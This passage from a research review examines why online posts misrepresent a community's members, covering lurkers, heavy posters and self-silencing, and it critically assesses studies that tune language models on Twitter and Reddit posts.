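A single toxic comment puts an account in the toxic group, so people who write more are more likely to land in it, even if their comments are no more toxic than anyone else's. If one comment in 1,000 were toxic no matter who wrote it, someone with 1,000 comments would have a 63% chance of being in the group, and someone with ten would have a 1% chance. The toxic accounts' unusually high output therefore doesn't show that prolific accounts are more toxic per comment. The Naver study avoids this problem because it compares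 the proportion of hostile comments in each group.

### Why the figures cannot be compared directly

| Study | Platform | Who is in the base | Period | Share written by the most active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Mierlo | Health forums | Registered members, including silent ones | 4 to 11 years | Top 1%: 74% |
| Pew Research Center | Twitter | Public account holders, including silent ones | 3 months | Top 25%: 97% |
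| Kim and Noh | Naver News | Commenters only | Monthly rankings, averaged | Top 10%: 50% |
| Goyal, Pal and colleagues | Reddit | Authors only | 2 weeks | Top 1%: 13.5% |

The table's figures for the health forums and Reddit differ more than fivefold, but they define the top 1% differently. Van Mierlo's top 1% is a share of all members, including those who never posted, while Reddit's is a share of only those who posted. The top 1% of van Mierlo's members were 641 people, or about 5% of those who ever posted. Counting silent members makes the top group larger, which increases its share of the posts.

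The Gini index is just as sensitive. If L is the share of members who are silent, then

Gini for all members = L + (1 − L) × Gini for authors

Adding the invented forum's 900 lurkers raises its Gini from 0.72 to 0.97. If nine in ten readers of the five subreddits were silent, counting them would raise Reddit's Gini from 0.47 to 0.95 without any change in the posts. The Palma index cannot be calculated when 40% or more of the members never post, because it divides by the bottom 40%'s share, which is then zero. Because Kim and Noh left out non-commenters, they describe their inequality figures as probably a lower bound.

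The gap between regulars and visitors also depends on the length of the period counted. Suppose one regular writes ten comments every month, and a different visitor writes one each month. The regular writes ten times as much as the visitor in any single month, but 120 times as much as each of the twelve visitors over a year.

The Naver data seem to show this effect on a large scale. Kim and Noh's classifier samples contained about 2 million comments from the top 10% of users and 29,000 from the bottom 40%. If each sample was 1% of its group's comments, as they describe, the top 10% wrote about 76% of all comments and the bottom 40% about 1%. That is far more uneven than the averages of 50% and 15%. The most likely explanation is that Kim and Noh ranked users over the full 13 years for these samples, instead of month by month. For a community-tuned model, the relevant figure is the one for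 the period the training data cover. A researcher who collects ten years of posts to get enough text may end up with more concentrated authorship than the forum has in any given month.

Logs also count accounts rather than people. One person can have several accounts, and software can post through an account. Wojcik and Hughes found that 25% of the most active tenth of tweeters had let automated tools post for them, compared with 15% of other users. Kim and Noh found repetitive, bot-like commenting in only a small minority of their top 1%.

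### What silent members think

Nielsen argued in 2006 that the 1% who contribute "almost certainly differ" from the 90% who never post. He may be right, but posting logs cannot confirm it because they show only that a lurker has posted nothing. That lurker might agree with every post and have nothing to add, disagree but want to avoid a fight, or have registered years ago and never come back.

If half of the people who post on a forum hold some view, the share of all members who hold it depends on the lurkers. On van Mierlo's forums, where 19.4% of members posted, that share could range from about 10%, if no lurkers held the view, to about 90%, if all of them did. In the narcolepsy group, where 59.7% took part, the range would be about 30% to 70%. No range can be calculated for the five subreddits, because the count covers only people who posted.

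Researchers can get around this by starting with a list of people instead of a collection of posts. Pew recruited Twitter users through a survey panel, which also let it compare the attitudes of heavy and light tweeters. TU Dresden's *New Paper* (2025) describes a field experiment in which 520 participants discussed 20 political issues in six private Reddit communities over four weeks, so the researchers knew who had joined but said nothing. They also tried paying people to take part. According to Max Planck Society's *Online discussions*, the money broadened participation but made it only moderately more equal. Even paid members leave much of the writing to others, so researchers will usually have to ask quiet members what they think.

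## Surveys that compare what members think with what gets posted

Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, compared the politics of members of r/politics, Reddit's large forum for American political news, with the politics of what gets posted there. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 218 who said they were active members and who could pick out which headlines belonged on the forum. Of these members, 58.6% described themselves as liberal. Every post on r/politics has to link to a news article, so the researchers classified 50,000 posts from 2022 and 2023 by the political leaning of the news outlet. Of the posts they could classify, 74.4% linked to liberal outlets.

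A gap of nearly 16 points could arise because liberals post more than other members, or because conservatives and moderates keep their opinions to themselves. The method could also account for part of it. A conservative may well post a liberal newspaper's report of a Republican victory, so the outlet doesn't reliably show the poster's opinion. The forum accepts links only from an approved list of outlets, which may itself favor one side, and about 41% of the links led to unrated outlets. People who take paid surveys may also differ from the forum's other members.

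### The spiral of silence

The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the best-known explanation of why people keep opinions to themselves, the spiral of silence. In her theory, people who believe that most of the group disagrees with them fear isolation, so they say less. Their opinion then looks rarer than it is, which discourages others who hold it from speaking, and the cycle repeats. Noelle-Neumann called the few who speak up anyway the "hard core" and the "avant-garde".

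In this theory, people keep quiet when they think the majority disagrees with them, even if they are wrong about what the majority thinks. Suppose most members of a forum privately oppose a high marijuana tax, but each of them thinks the others support it. The opponents will keep quiet, and a model tuned on the posts will learn to support the tax.

An early survey on social media asked about Edward Snowden, who leaked details of American government surveillance. According to Inquirer Technology's *Study*, just 42% of Facebook or Twitter users were willing to post about the case. Facebook users were twice as likely to join a discussion on the site if they felt their network agreed with them.

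Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on Reddit with a second survey. Topics taken from existing posts would have missed the opinions people hide, so the researchers had GPT-4 propose controversial topics for r/politics and r/worldnews, with a statement for each side. They then asked members of those forums to check that the topics belonged there. The survey covered eleven topics, including abortion, affirmative action and military spending.

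Participants named up to three political subreddits where they were active and chose topics relevant to each. For each topic, they picked the statement closer to their own view, then rated how much they agreed with it and how much they thought most of the subreddit's members did. They then imagined a discussion in which nobody had yet made that point, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to post it from their main account. The researchers dropped any opinion that the participant thought had no place on the subreddit. This and other checks left 439 responses from 58 people about twelve subreddits.

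Participants rated themselves likely to post (above the midpoint of a seven-point scale) in 47.2% of responses when they thought most members agreed with them, and in 27.9% when they thought they were in the minority. The paper elsewhere gives the first figure as 52.8%, which is 100 minus 47.2, so one of the two is probably a mistake. Thinking they were in the minority lowered people's ratings by about 0.76 points, after the researchers controlled for how often they posted, how strongly they agreed with the statement and how prone they were to self-censorship in general.

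Forty-two of the 58 participants believed that at least one of their opinions was in the minority. The people who self-silence therefore vary by subject, and most members may hold back on one subject while posting freely on others.

A rough calculation shows how much self-silencing could distort what gets posted. Suppose that 58.6% of a forum's members are liberal, that all the liberals think they are in the majority and everyone else thinks they are in the minority, and that members post at the two rates from the survey, with nobody posting more than once. Then 27.7% of members post a liberal opinion and 11.6% post another one, so about 70.5% of posts are liberal. Self-silencing of this size would produce most of the gap on r/politics, even without anyone posting repeatedly. This shows only that self-silencing could explain most of the gap, since posting a news link is different from stating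 an opinion in a comment.

The survey is small. It collected 439 responses, an average of seven or eight per person, and the average ratings in the paper imply that only about a quarter of them concerned minority opinions. The paper's headline figure, that people in the minority stay silent 72.1% of the time, includes those who said they were neither likely nor unlikely to post. The survey was run only once, so it measures self-silencing but not whether silence leads to more silence.

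The scenario was also hypothetical. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) examines what happened after X stopped showing who had liked a post. People said they would be more willing to like controversial posts, but engagement with such posts did not rise. Zhao and colleagues' comparison still holds if Reddit users overstate their willingness to post by the same proportion whether or not they feel outnumbered. It would fail if people overestimate or underestimate their willingness only when they disagree with the group.

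The gap was smaller for upvoting, which is anonymous. Participants were likely to upvote 83.0% of the majority opinions they agreed with and 65.4% of the minority ones. They would upvote 53.3% of the minority opinions that they would not post. The upvoting gap was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for other differences, and they had not planned the analysis in advance.

### Lurkers and heavy posters in a field experiment

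Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, observed what people posted instead of asking what they would post. This was the four-week experiment that TU Dresden described, with 520 participants in six private Reddit communities. The researchers recruited US participants through Reddit advertisements, surveyed them and assigned them to the communities at random. In the summer of 2024, the researchers posted political statements for discussion, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Of the participants, 331 wrote a total of 5,819 comments and 189 wrote none. The most prolific participant wrote 114.

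Participants also answered a survey every week, so the researchers could ask lurkers what they thought of the discussions. They excluded people who neither commented nor answered any weekly survey, reasoning that those people had stopped paying attention. They then analyzed separately what predicted whether someone commented and what predicted how many comments the commenters wrote.

No demographic characteristic significantly predicted silence. But lurkers were more likely than commenters to find the group toxic and polarised, and less likely to find it respectful or knowledgeable. They also enjoyed the discussions less and thought them less constructive. Among commenters, men wrote more, as did people with a strong interest in politics and people who had said beforehand that they often comment online.

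Some people who found the group toxic, polarised and ill-informed stayed silent, but surprisingly, those who did comment wrote more than other commenters. Oswald and colleagues think that hostile discussions drive sensitive people away, leaving those who mind hostility less. Heavy posting could also partly explain the negative impressions, because people reported them during the four weeks and someone who comments every day gets into more arguments.

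Commenters also wrote more when they saw their own opinions as further from the group's, the opposite of what the spiral of silence predicts. But Zhao and colleagues asked about posting one particular opinion, while Oswald and colleagues counted all of a person's comments. Someone who thinks they disagree with a group could write a lot and still leave out the opinion that would annoy its members most. The participants also mostly agreed with one another, so few were badly outnumbered by people they strongly disagreed with.

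Oswald and colleagues do not report that ideology or extreme opinions predicted silence or heavy posting. The experiment was a weak test of both, because most participants placed themselves left of centre and opinions on several issues were nearly uniform. However, right-leaning participants were less likely to join a group and then disappear.

Some silent participants said they "could not add anything", and others felt intimidated by how sophisticated the discussion was. Neither reason involves disagreement, so lurkers who give them may hold much the same opinions as the people who post. Active and silent participants' political opinions also changed in similar ways over the four weeks.

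The researchers tried two ways of getting more people to take part. In two of the six groups, they offered participants $2 for each day they wrote at least one serious comment, up to $40. These payments made commenting only moderately more equal. In two other groups, they reminded people to stay civil and switched on Reddit's automatic filters, which together had no detectable effect on participation or toxicity. Comments were mild in all six groups, with an average toxicity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was little toxicity for the reminders to reduce.

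### Heavy tweeters with ordinary opinions

Pew's surveys of Twitter users provide the best evidence that heavy posters can be representative. Wojcik and Hughes compared the attitudes of the most active 10% of American adult users with those of everyone else on the site, including people who rarely tweeted.

| | Most active 10% | Other 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat, or leaning Democratic | 61% | 60% |
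| Society treats Black people less fairly than white people | 64% | 64% |
| Immigrants strengthen the country | 70% | 65% |
| Women still face significant obstacles that men do not | 69% | 62% |

The most active users wrote 80% of the tweets, but this has little effect on the mix of opinions in the tweets if their views are similar to other users'. The difference in views is largest on the question about women. People who see significant obstacles for women make up 62.7% of users and would write 67.6% of tweets if everyone within each group tweeted equally. That gap is about 5 points, compared with 21.5 on the invented forum, where heavy and light posters disagreed much more. Some of the 5-point gap may be due to chance, since the top tenth of the sample was only about 280 people.

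Pew Research Center reached a similar conclusion in 2021, when it compared people who averaged at least 20 tweets a month with those who tweeted less. The two groups had broadly similar attitudes and demographics, except that 44% of the heavy tweeters were under 30, compared with 20% of the others. They differed far more in how they used Twitter, with 77% of the heavy tweeters saying they used it to express their opinions, compared with 29% of the others. Heavy tweeters were also about twice as likely to have experienced harassment there, yet less likely to call the tone of discussions a major problem. Similarly, the people who kept posting in the Reddit experiment seemed to tolerate hostility better.

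### Strong opinions and missing neutrals

On other questions, the differences on Twitter were large. Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* linked the survey answers of 2,427 American adults to more than 1.1 million tweets they wrote between June 2018 and June 2019. It then compared people by their opinion of Donald Trump, who was president at the time.

| View of Trump | Share of users | Share of all tweets | Share of tweets about national politics |
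|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disapprove | 55% | 80% | 72% |
| Strongly approve | 15% | 11% | 25% |
| Everyone else | 30% | 9% | 3% |

People without strong feelings about Trump were 30% of users but wrote only 3% of the political tweets. The balance between the two committed camps changed much less. Strong disapprovers were 79% of the people in those camps and wrote 74% of the camps' political tweets. A model tuned on these tweets might therefore learn roughly how many opponents Trump had for each supporter, but hardly anything from people who felt mildly about him. (Pew did not check whether each tweet praised or criticised Trump, so the shares describe the authors rather than what they wrote.)

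The political tweeters were also more likely than the quietest users to be Democrats. Of those who tweeted at least five times in the year, including at least twice about national politics, 67% were Democrats or leaned that way, compared with 54% of those who tweeted fewer than five times. Wojcik and Hughes's comparison would tend to hide this difference, because their bottom 90% combined people who barely tweeted with people who tweeted fairly often. Political tweeters were more hostile to the other party, too. Among Republicans, 51% of those who tweeted about politics felt very cold towards Democrats, compared with about a third of the rest.

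*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) finds the same pattern in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. On both Facebook and Twitter, people who more strongly preferred their own party to the other posted about politics more often, and centrists posted least. The most frequent political posters on Twitter were Democrats in 2020 and strong Republicans in 2024, after the site had become X. Models tuned on political tweets from those two years could lean in opposite directions even if no user had changed their mind.

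People without strong opinions were also underrepresented in posts about topics other than American party politics. Gong, Lim and colleagues, in *On Unravelling Opinions of Issue Specific-Silent Users in Social Media*, surveyed 108 Twitter users and 74 Facebook users in Singapore, most of them students, about seven issues such as public transport and jobs. On every issue, more than half of the interested users never posted about it. Wherever there were enough users to compare, these silent users were more often neutral and less often positive than those who posted. On public transport, for example, 37.5% of the Twitter users who posted were positive, compared with 30.6% of those who were interested but silent. Silent users were more negative than those who posted on some issues and less negative on others.

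### From an opinion to a post

All of these comparisons concern who posts, but a post also may not reveal what its author thinks. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, tested this with 1,129 Americans who had answered surveys about Trump, lockdowns, face masks and Covid vaccines. The researchers read 1,372 of these people's tweets, judged which side each author was on, and compared their judgements with the survey answers.

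Among people who took a side in the survey, tweets were often a good guide to their views. Those whose tweets seemed to support Trump, or to oppose masks, vaccines or lockdowns, had said the same in the survey more than 90% of the time. But the researchers almost never identified a neutral person from a tweet. They counted 44% of respondents as neutral about vaccines, including people who were only somewhat likely to get one, and 37% as neutral about lockdowns. Only 14% of everyone surveyed had given a Twitter handle, so the results may not hold for more private users.

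Complaints were particularly misleading. Of the tweets about lockdowns, 6.4% mentioned homeschooling, mostly because parents were exhausted by it, yet many of the same parents supported lockdowns as a health measure. Gong and colleagues found a similar gap in Singapore. Of 5,291 posts about the seven issues they studied, 27% were negative and 9% positive, although more survey respondents felt positive than negative. Someone who posts whenever a train is crowded may still think the trains are good. A model tuned on those posts would probably give angrier answers about public transport than the passengers would, even if every passenger had posted equally often.

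People also adjust what they write to their audience. *Silence and Noise* (2026) reports that people who felt they had little support were more likely to stay silent, and that when they did speak, what they said in public differed more from what they believed.

### When volume and opinion go together

Who posts depends heavily on the subject. Pokhriyal, Valentino and Vosoughi (2023), in *Quantifying participation biases on social media*, study participation bias, which comes from who speaks up rather than who has an account. According to Dartmouth's *Defining Participation Bias in Social Media* (2023), this bias varies by topic because people join in on subjects that interest them or that they feel comfortable discussing in public. In Pew's figures, for example, strong supporters of Trump wrote less than their share of tweets overall but far more than their share of political ones. A researcher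 who measured the bias across all of a community's posts could therefore get its direction wrong for the subject the model will be asked about.

Self-silencing depends on the subject too. In Zhao and colleagues' survey, people were about four times as likely to share an opinion on affirmative action when they thought they were in the majority. On drone warfare, they were slightly more willing to share a minority opinion. This exception may be due to chance, because the survey had so few responses per topic.

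The link between posting and expecting agreement varies by platform. Gong and colleagues found that on Facebook, 56.3% of those who posted about public transport thought their friends agreed with them, compared with 39.3% of those who stayed silent. On Twitter the figures were 46.8% and 50.0%, so people who posted were, if anything, less likely to think others agreed. The researchers suggest that Facebook users avoid arguments because their contacts are friends and family. Reddit users are mostly anonymous, but votes may take the place of friends' approval. In Oswald and colleagues' experiment, participants whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes went on to comment more. If members upvote opinions they share, people who agree with the majority will write a growing share of the posts.

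Reddit users can also post an opinion that is unpopular in one subreddit in another where more members share it. Zhao and colleagues found that opposition to abortion was a minority position on r/politics but the majority one on r/conservative, and a few participants were more willing to share an opinion on a subreddit where most members agreed with it. If many people do this, the opinions posted on each forum will be more uniform than those its members hold, and the outputs of models tuned on two forums will differ more than the members' opinions do. On r/changemyview and r/conspiracy, where members may welcome dissent, some participants were instead more willing to share a minority opinion.

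Moderation may suppress minority opinions in particular. On subreddits with higher removal rates, participants were less willing to share opinions they believed to be in the minority, while their willingness to share majority opinions hardly differed. Zhao and colleagues had expected people to speak more freely where moderators removed more posts, since removal keeps out abuse. Participants were more willing to share minority opinions on subreddits whose members seemed diverse to them. Both effects were about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale for a typical difference between subreddits. These are correlations, so forums where the majority is easily offended may attract strict moderators.

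How much people post is less closely related to their opinions on a subject when they post for unrelated reasons. Nearly half of the heavy tweeters in Pew's 2021 survey said they used Twitter mainly for entertainment, and only 17% mainly to express opinions. Someone who tweets all day about television may have ordinary opinions on immigration, which probably helps explain why heavy tweeters looked so similar to other users on general questions. But a researcher building a model to answer questions about immigration would keep only the tweets about immigration, so the training data would come only from people who cared enough about the subject to tweet about it.

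## Tests of models tuned on a community's posts

A model can reproduce a forum's posts accurately and still be wrong about its members. On r/politics, for example, the links that people posted leaned more liberal than the members Zhao and colleagues surveyed, so no model could match both. *Fidelity to text* is how closely a model's output resembles what the community posted. *Fidelity to members* is how closely its answers match those that all members, including lurkers, would give if each were asked. A study's evidence about members depends on what the researchers compared the model's answers with, and most have used posts or something derived from posts.

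### A national survey as the yardstick

Jiang and colleagues compared their models with a survey. They started with about a million American Twitter users who had each posted at least ten original tweets around the 2020 election. They counted users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. About a quarter of the users qualified as one or the other. The researchers took 4.76 million tweets from each group, written between January 2019 and April 10, 2020, and tuned a copy of GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, on each set.

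On the last day covered by the tweets, the American National Election Studies began a survey that asked 3,080 adults to rate 16 public figures and 14 groups from 0 (least favorable) to 100 (most favorable). Jiang and colleagues gave each model openings such as "Joe Biden is the", scored the completions as negative, neutral or positive, and averaged the scores. If the Democratic model's average was higher than the Republican model's, they predicted that Democrats rated Biden more warmly than Republicans did.

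| Method | Items predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always answering "Democrats" | 70.0% |
| Average sentiment of real tweets containing the full name | 86.7% |
| Average sentiment of real tweets containing the surname | 93.3% |
| Untuned GPT-3, told to answer as a Democrat or Republican (best wording) | 93.3% |
| Tuned GPT-2, given only the name | 84.7% |
| Tuned GPT-2, best wording | 97.3% |

The researchers tried four wordings on the same 30 items. The tuned models beat the surname search with only two of the wordings, by about one item each. When the researchers scored the completions with a simpler word-list classifier, the tuned models got 93.3%, the same as the surname search. For this purpose, a researcher could have learned nearly as much by searching the tweets.

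The test also checks only which party is warmer. Democrats rated labor unions 60.7 on average, and Republicans rated them 44.9. The models get this item right if the Democratic one is more positive about unions by any amount. That makes it hard to tell whether the models give the typical member's answer or the heavy poster's. If the people who tweet most hold their party's usual opinions more strongly than its other supporters, the average across posts will exaggerate the gap between the parties but rarely reverse it. A model that matched either the average member or the average post would then score close to 100%. Errors are most likely to show on items where the parties nearly agree. Only five items had a gap of less than ten points, and they included "White people", the one item the tuned models missed.

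The results for Anthony Fauci, the government scientist who became prominent during the Covid pandemic, show how much the test can miss. In the survey, Republicans gave him an average of 58.3, on the favorable side of the scale and only about 8 points below the Democrats. But after the words "Dr. Fauci is a", the Republican model's most likely next word was "liar", with a probability of 3.0%, and "hero" came third. The Democratic model gave "hero" a probability of 10.4%. Someone who saw only these word lists would probably conclude that Republicans disliked Fauci.

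The way Jiang and colleagues chose their users probably made the direction easier to predict. They left out anyone who followed politicians from both parties and anyone who followed none, but the survey's party averages include such people. They also used equal numbers of tweets from each party without weighting authors equally, so people who tweeted more counted for more. Both choices tend to make the training text less representative of the average party supporter. The 97.3% score means that this seldom changed which party was warmer, but it doesn't measure how far the models' opinions were from those of the parties' supporters.

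One result does look like a distortion. When Jiang and colleagues ranked the 16 public figures by how positively each model wrote about them, Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination, ranked high with both models. In the survey, he ranked only 11th among Democrats and 8th among Republicans. The error was already in the tweets. When the researchers averaged the sentiment of real tweets about Yang instead of the models' output, he came first among Democrats and third among Republicans. They blamed Twitter's sampling bias. Perhaps few people tweeted about Yang unless they liked him.

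The models had learned the tweets about Yang well, which made them wrong about how the parties' supporters viewed him. Yang still counts as a success in the main test because Democrats did rate him more warmly than Republicans did.

Jiang and colleagues also tuned a single GPT-2 on both parties' tweets and told it to answer as a Democrat or as a Republican. Depending on the wording, it got between 38% and 53% of the items right, worse than the untuned GPT-2 and far worse than always answering "Democrats". The researchers suspect that the two sides' sentiments cancelled out. A forum with two factions could pose the same problem, since its posts aren't labelled by faction and tuning blends everyone who posts. A newer, larger model might separate the two sides better than GPT-2 did.

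*Reading Between the Tweets* (2024) extends the method to communities of people who share the same news sources. It uses 41 million tweets by 135,000 users, about 300 each, and treats the average answers of all liberals and of all conservatives in the same national survey as correct. This can show whether a community's model sounds more like American liberals or American conservatives. If the community held unusual opinions and its model reproduced them, the test would count those answers as errors.

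### When the answer key comes from the posts

He and colleagues had no survey of their forums to compare with, so they had GPT-4o write both the training answers and the test. They collected comments and posts from 2019 to 2022 and gave GPT-4o at most five batches of 50 per topic from each forum. With 41 political topics, they could use at most about 10,000 of r/Conservative's 2.4 million comments and posts. The limit kept popular topics from dominating, but the researchers picked comments at random within each topic, so frequent posters still made up more of the sample.

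For each set of batches, GPT-4o wrote three open questions for training and two multiple-choice questions for testing, with an answer from every forum. The researchers tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on 85% of the sets and tested them on multiple-choice questions from the rest. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Llama, politics | GPT-3.5, politics | Llama, diet | GPT-3.5, diet |
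|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 comments in the prompt | 21.7% | 45.3% | 27.6% | 59.1% |
| Forum's name in the prompt | 61.6% | 51.2% | 65.8% | 64.9% |
| Tuned | 60.2% | 58.8% | 69.2% | 66.2% |
| Tuned, with the name in the prompt | 63.0% | 60.5% | 67.8% | 65.7% |

Tuning was much better than pasting comments into the prompt, partly because Llama often responded to the long prompt with irrelevant text. But it was only slightly better than naming the forum in the prompt, except for GPT-3.5 on politics. That exception disappeared when the test covered political topics absent from the training data, where GPT-3.5 scored 62.6% after tuning and 64.2% when prompted with the forum's name. The scores are also imprecise. The test had only about 20 to 30 questions for each political forum, so one question could change a forum's score by 3 to 5 points.

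Surprisingly, a forum's name works almost as well as training on its comments. The models may already have learned a lot about these forums in pretraining. GPT-4o may also have relied on general assumptions about r/Conservative when it wrote the answer key. A model with similar assumptions would then score well regardless of what the members believe. He et al. told GPT-4o not to use background knowledge but left the forums' names in the prompt.

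Some of the questions were about the posts themselves, such as what main reason commenters gave for staying out of Ukraine, or which argument supporters of abortion rights often use. A member could answer either question correctly while holding the opposite opinion.

To check GPT-4o's answer key, He and colleagues had people who knew the subject look up relevant posts and answer 20 of the political questions and 10 of the diet questions. The researchers describe the agreement with GPT-4o as strong for most forums. It was 75% for r/Liberal, but 55% for r/Conservative and 50% for the eating-disorder forum, and nobody checked r/NeutralPolitics. For six of the seven forums they checked, the tuned Llama agreed with the key at least as often as the human readers did. The samples are tiny and the two comparisons did not use the same questions, but we would expect this result if Llama had learned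 GPT-4o's reading of the forum, including its mistakes. If GPT-4o took a sarcastic comment literally, the error could appear in both the training answers and the key. He and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-4o for both may exaggerate the alignment.

They also found almost no agreement between the keys for r/Liberal and r/Conservative, with a score of 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They interpret this as evidence of polarisation, but they had asked GPT-4o for contrast, so the score is a poor measure of how far apart the members are.

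In *STEER-BENCH*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on 30 pairs of contrasting subreddits, such as r/Parenting and r/childfree. They took posts and comments from 2024, removed those that moderators had taken down, and asked GPT-4o to write questions and answers from the rest, with the forums labeled only "r/A" and "r/B". Hiding the names makes it harder for GPT-4o to rely on a forum's reputation, although a comment about wanting no children may still reveal which forum it came from. The best of the 13 models they tested matched the answer key about 65% of the time.

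The abstract compares this with an accuracy of 81% for human experts, but the human annotators chose between two options, while the models chose from four. The 81% may also be a measure of agreement rather than accuracy, since the body of the paper reports a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.815 between the annotators and GPT-4o.

Tuning did worse than prompting for most of the models on which Chen and colleagues tried both. Qwen-2.5-14B scored 60.7% with 12 examples on the same topic in the prompt and 56.5% after tuning. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.5% with prompting and 50.9% after tuning. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the two smallest models, did better after tuning, with 37.7% against 34.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that 200 to 500 examples per forum were too few. So even a researcher who only wants to match a digest of the posts can't assume that tuning is the best way.

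### Opinions lost in the digest

Turning 50 comments into a single answer may distort a community's views even if every member posts equally often. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well models summarise public opinion. It used two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives. For each question, 1,000 Americans each wrote one opinion and said whether they thought it differed from what most people in the country believed. Eighteen models then summarised the opinions. A smaller model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

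Every model represented the self-described minority less well, by as much as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as a claim that tariffs help restart conversations about race. These scored about 0.03 lower than the others on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap was at most 0.002, so the small size of the minority groups doesn't explain the result.

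The gaps look small, but the 18 models' overall scores on a larger set of ten questions ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. The scoring model is also imperfect, as its scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings. The two ways of identifying a minority identified mostly different people. Many who felt outnumbered had written ordinary opinions hesitantly, and many people whose opinions were unusual did not realise it.

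Everyone wrote exactly one opinion, so unequal posting cannot have caused these gaps. On a forum, summarizing would add to any distortion from heavy posting and self-silencing. The digests that He and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used may lose more than these summaries did, because both teams told GPT-4o to answer each open question in fewer than 32 tokens, which leaves less room to mention disagreement. If 15 of the 50 comments in a batch opposed the rest, the training answer might omit them. A model trained on many such answers would present the forum as more united than it was.

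### Comparisons with the community's own words

Training on members' own words instead of a digest avoids this problem. Chu, He and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, starting with 2.6 million tweets about eating disorders, dieting and body image. They grouped users who retweeted one another and sorted the groups into six communities, including one that promotes eating disorders and one that opposes them. They removed retweets and replies, then kept up to 10,000 tweets per community, choosing those with the lowest perplexity.

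Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Tweets full of slang, misspellings or unusual claims score higher than tweets in conventional language. Chu and colleagues treat low perplexity as a sign of quality, and filtering for it probably removes a lot of garbled text. But they note that harmful communities often use coded language and misspellings to avoid moderation. The filter is likely to discard that sort of language. It favors conventional tweets regardless of who wrote them, so it could either raise or lower the share of heavy posters.

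Chu and colleagues paired each tweet with an instruction such as "What would you tweet?" and tuned Llama-3 on the pairs, along with 52,000 general examples meant to preserve its ability to follow instructions. Tweets made up only about 16% of the training examples even for the largest communities. The researchers asked the tuned models for tweets on 27 topics and removed any that were too similar to real ones. They compared the rest with the community's tweets and with tweets from an untuned model given 250 real examples in its prompt.

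On most measures, the tuned models' tweets were closer to the real tweets than the untuned model's were. A classifier identified the community behind a real tweet 74% of the time. On generated tweets, it scored 0.53 for the tuned models and 0.40 for the untuned model, on a measure that combines how many of each community's tweets it found with how often it was right. An expert compared 300 pairs of tweets, one from a tuned model and one from the untuned model, and preferred the tuned model's in 248. The tuned models also matched the emotional tone of most communities more closely. But for the community discussing weight-loss drugs, the tuned model's tweets were further in meaning from the real ones than the untuned model's were.

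These results are good evidence that the models' output resembles the community's tweets, but every test compares it with tweets or with an expert's idea of how the community tweets. A model that captured only the style and opinions of the most prolific authors could do just as well on these tests.

Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, tuned GPT-Neo 1.3B separately on comments from six sources, including a Christian forum, a Muslim forum and r/WallStreetBets, where people discuss trading shares. To compare the tuned models with the original, they gave each model 266 prompts about groups such as women, Muslims and poor people, collected 50 answers to each prompt, and scored the answers for sentiment and toxicity.

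Comparing each tuned model with the untuned one helps separate the effects of tuning from what was already there. On a scale from −1 to 1, the untuned model's average sentiment was 0.30 toward Christians and 0.17 toward Muslims. Tuning on the Christian forum widened the gap, with scores of 0.32 and 0.08. Tuning on the Muslim forum made the gap much smaller, with scores of 0.17 and 0.14, but the model still favored Christians.

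These results are not enough to conclude that the Christian forum's members dislike Muslims. Its posts that mention Muslims may mostly be about persecution or war, which would lower the sentiment score whatever the writer thought of Muslims. The classifiers are also biased: Wald and Pfahler point out that the word "gay" alone gets a high toxicity score and "poor" a negative sentiment score, and that the models often repeat words from the prompt.

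Nearly every answer from the r/WallStreetBets model either contained abusive language or was about banning a user from Reddit. Wald and Pfahler don't explain the answers about bans, but moderators and automated accounts often post standard notices of this kind, and a notice repeated thousands of times would strongly affect what a model learns. If that happened here, one of the largest influences on the model may have been moderation notices rather than traders' posts.

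A model can match a community's posts overall but differ from them on a particular question. *Polling Latent Opinions* (2022) describes a GPT model tuned on Yelp restaurant reviews. In the model's reviews of American restaurants, sentiment varied with the star rating in close agreement with the real reviews. But real reviews containing the phrase "No vegetarian options" were mostly negative, while those the model wrote from that phrase were mostly positive. The mismatch persisted when the researchers gave every star rating an equal share of the training data.

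Newer models can have a similar weakness when researchers prompt them instead of tuning them. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) gave Google's Gemini models news articles about Covid and asked how 207 subreddits would react. Naming the subreddit made the models considerably better at predicting which subreddits were generally more negative than others, but it made little difference to predictions for individual articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the community's attitude 63% of the time without the subreddit's name and 62% with it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 59% and 63%.

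This test took the most upvoted comments on each article, up to five, as the real reactions. Those comments show what voters chose to reward, and most readers may never have written down their reactions.

### Giving a questionnaire to a tuned model

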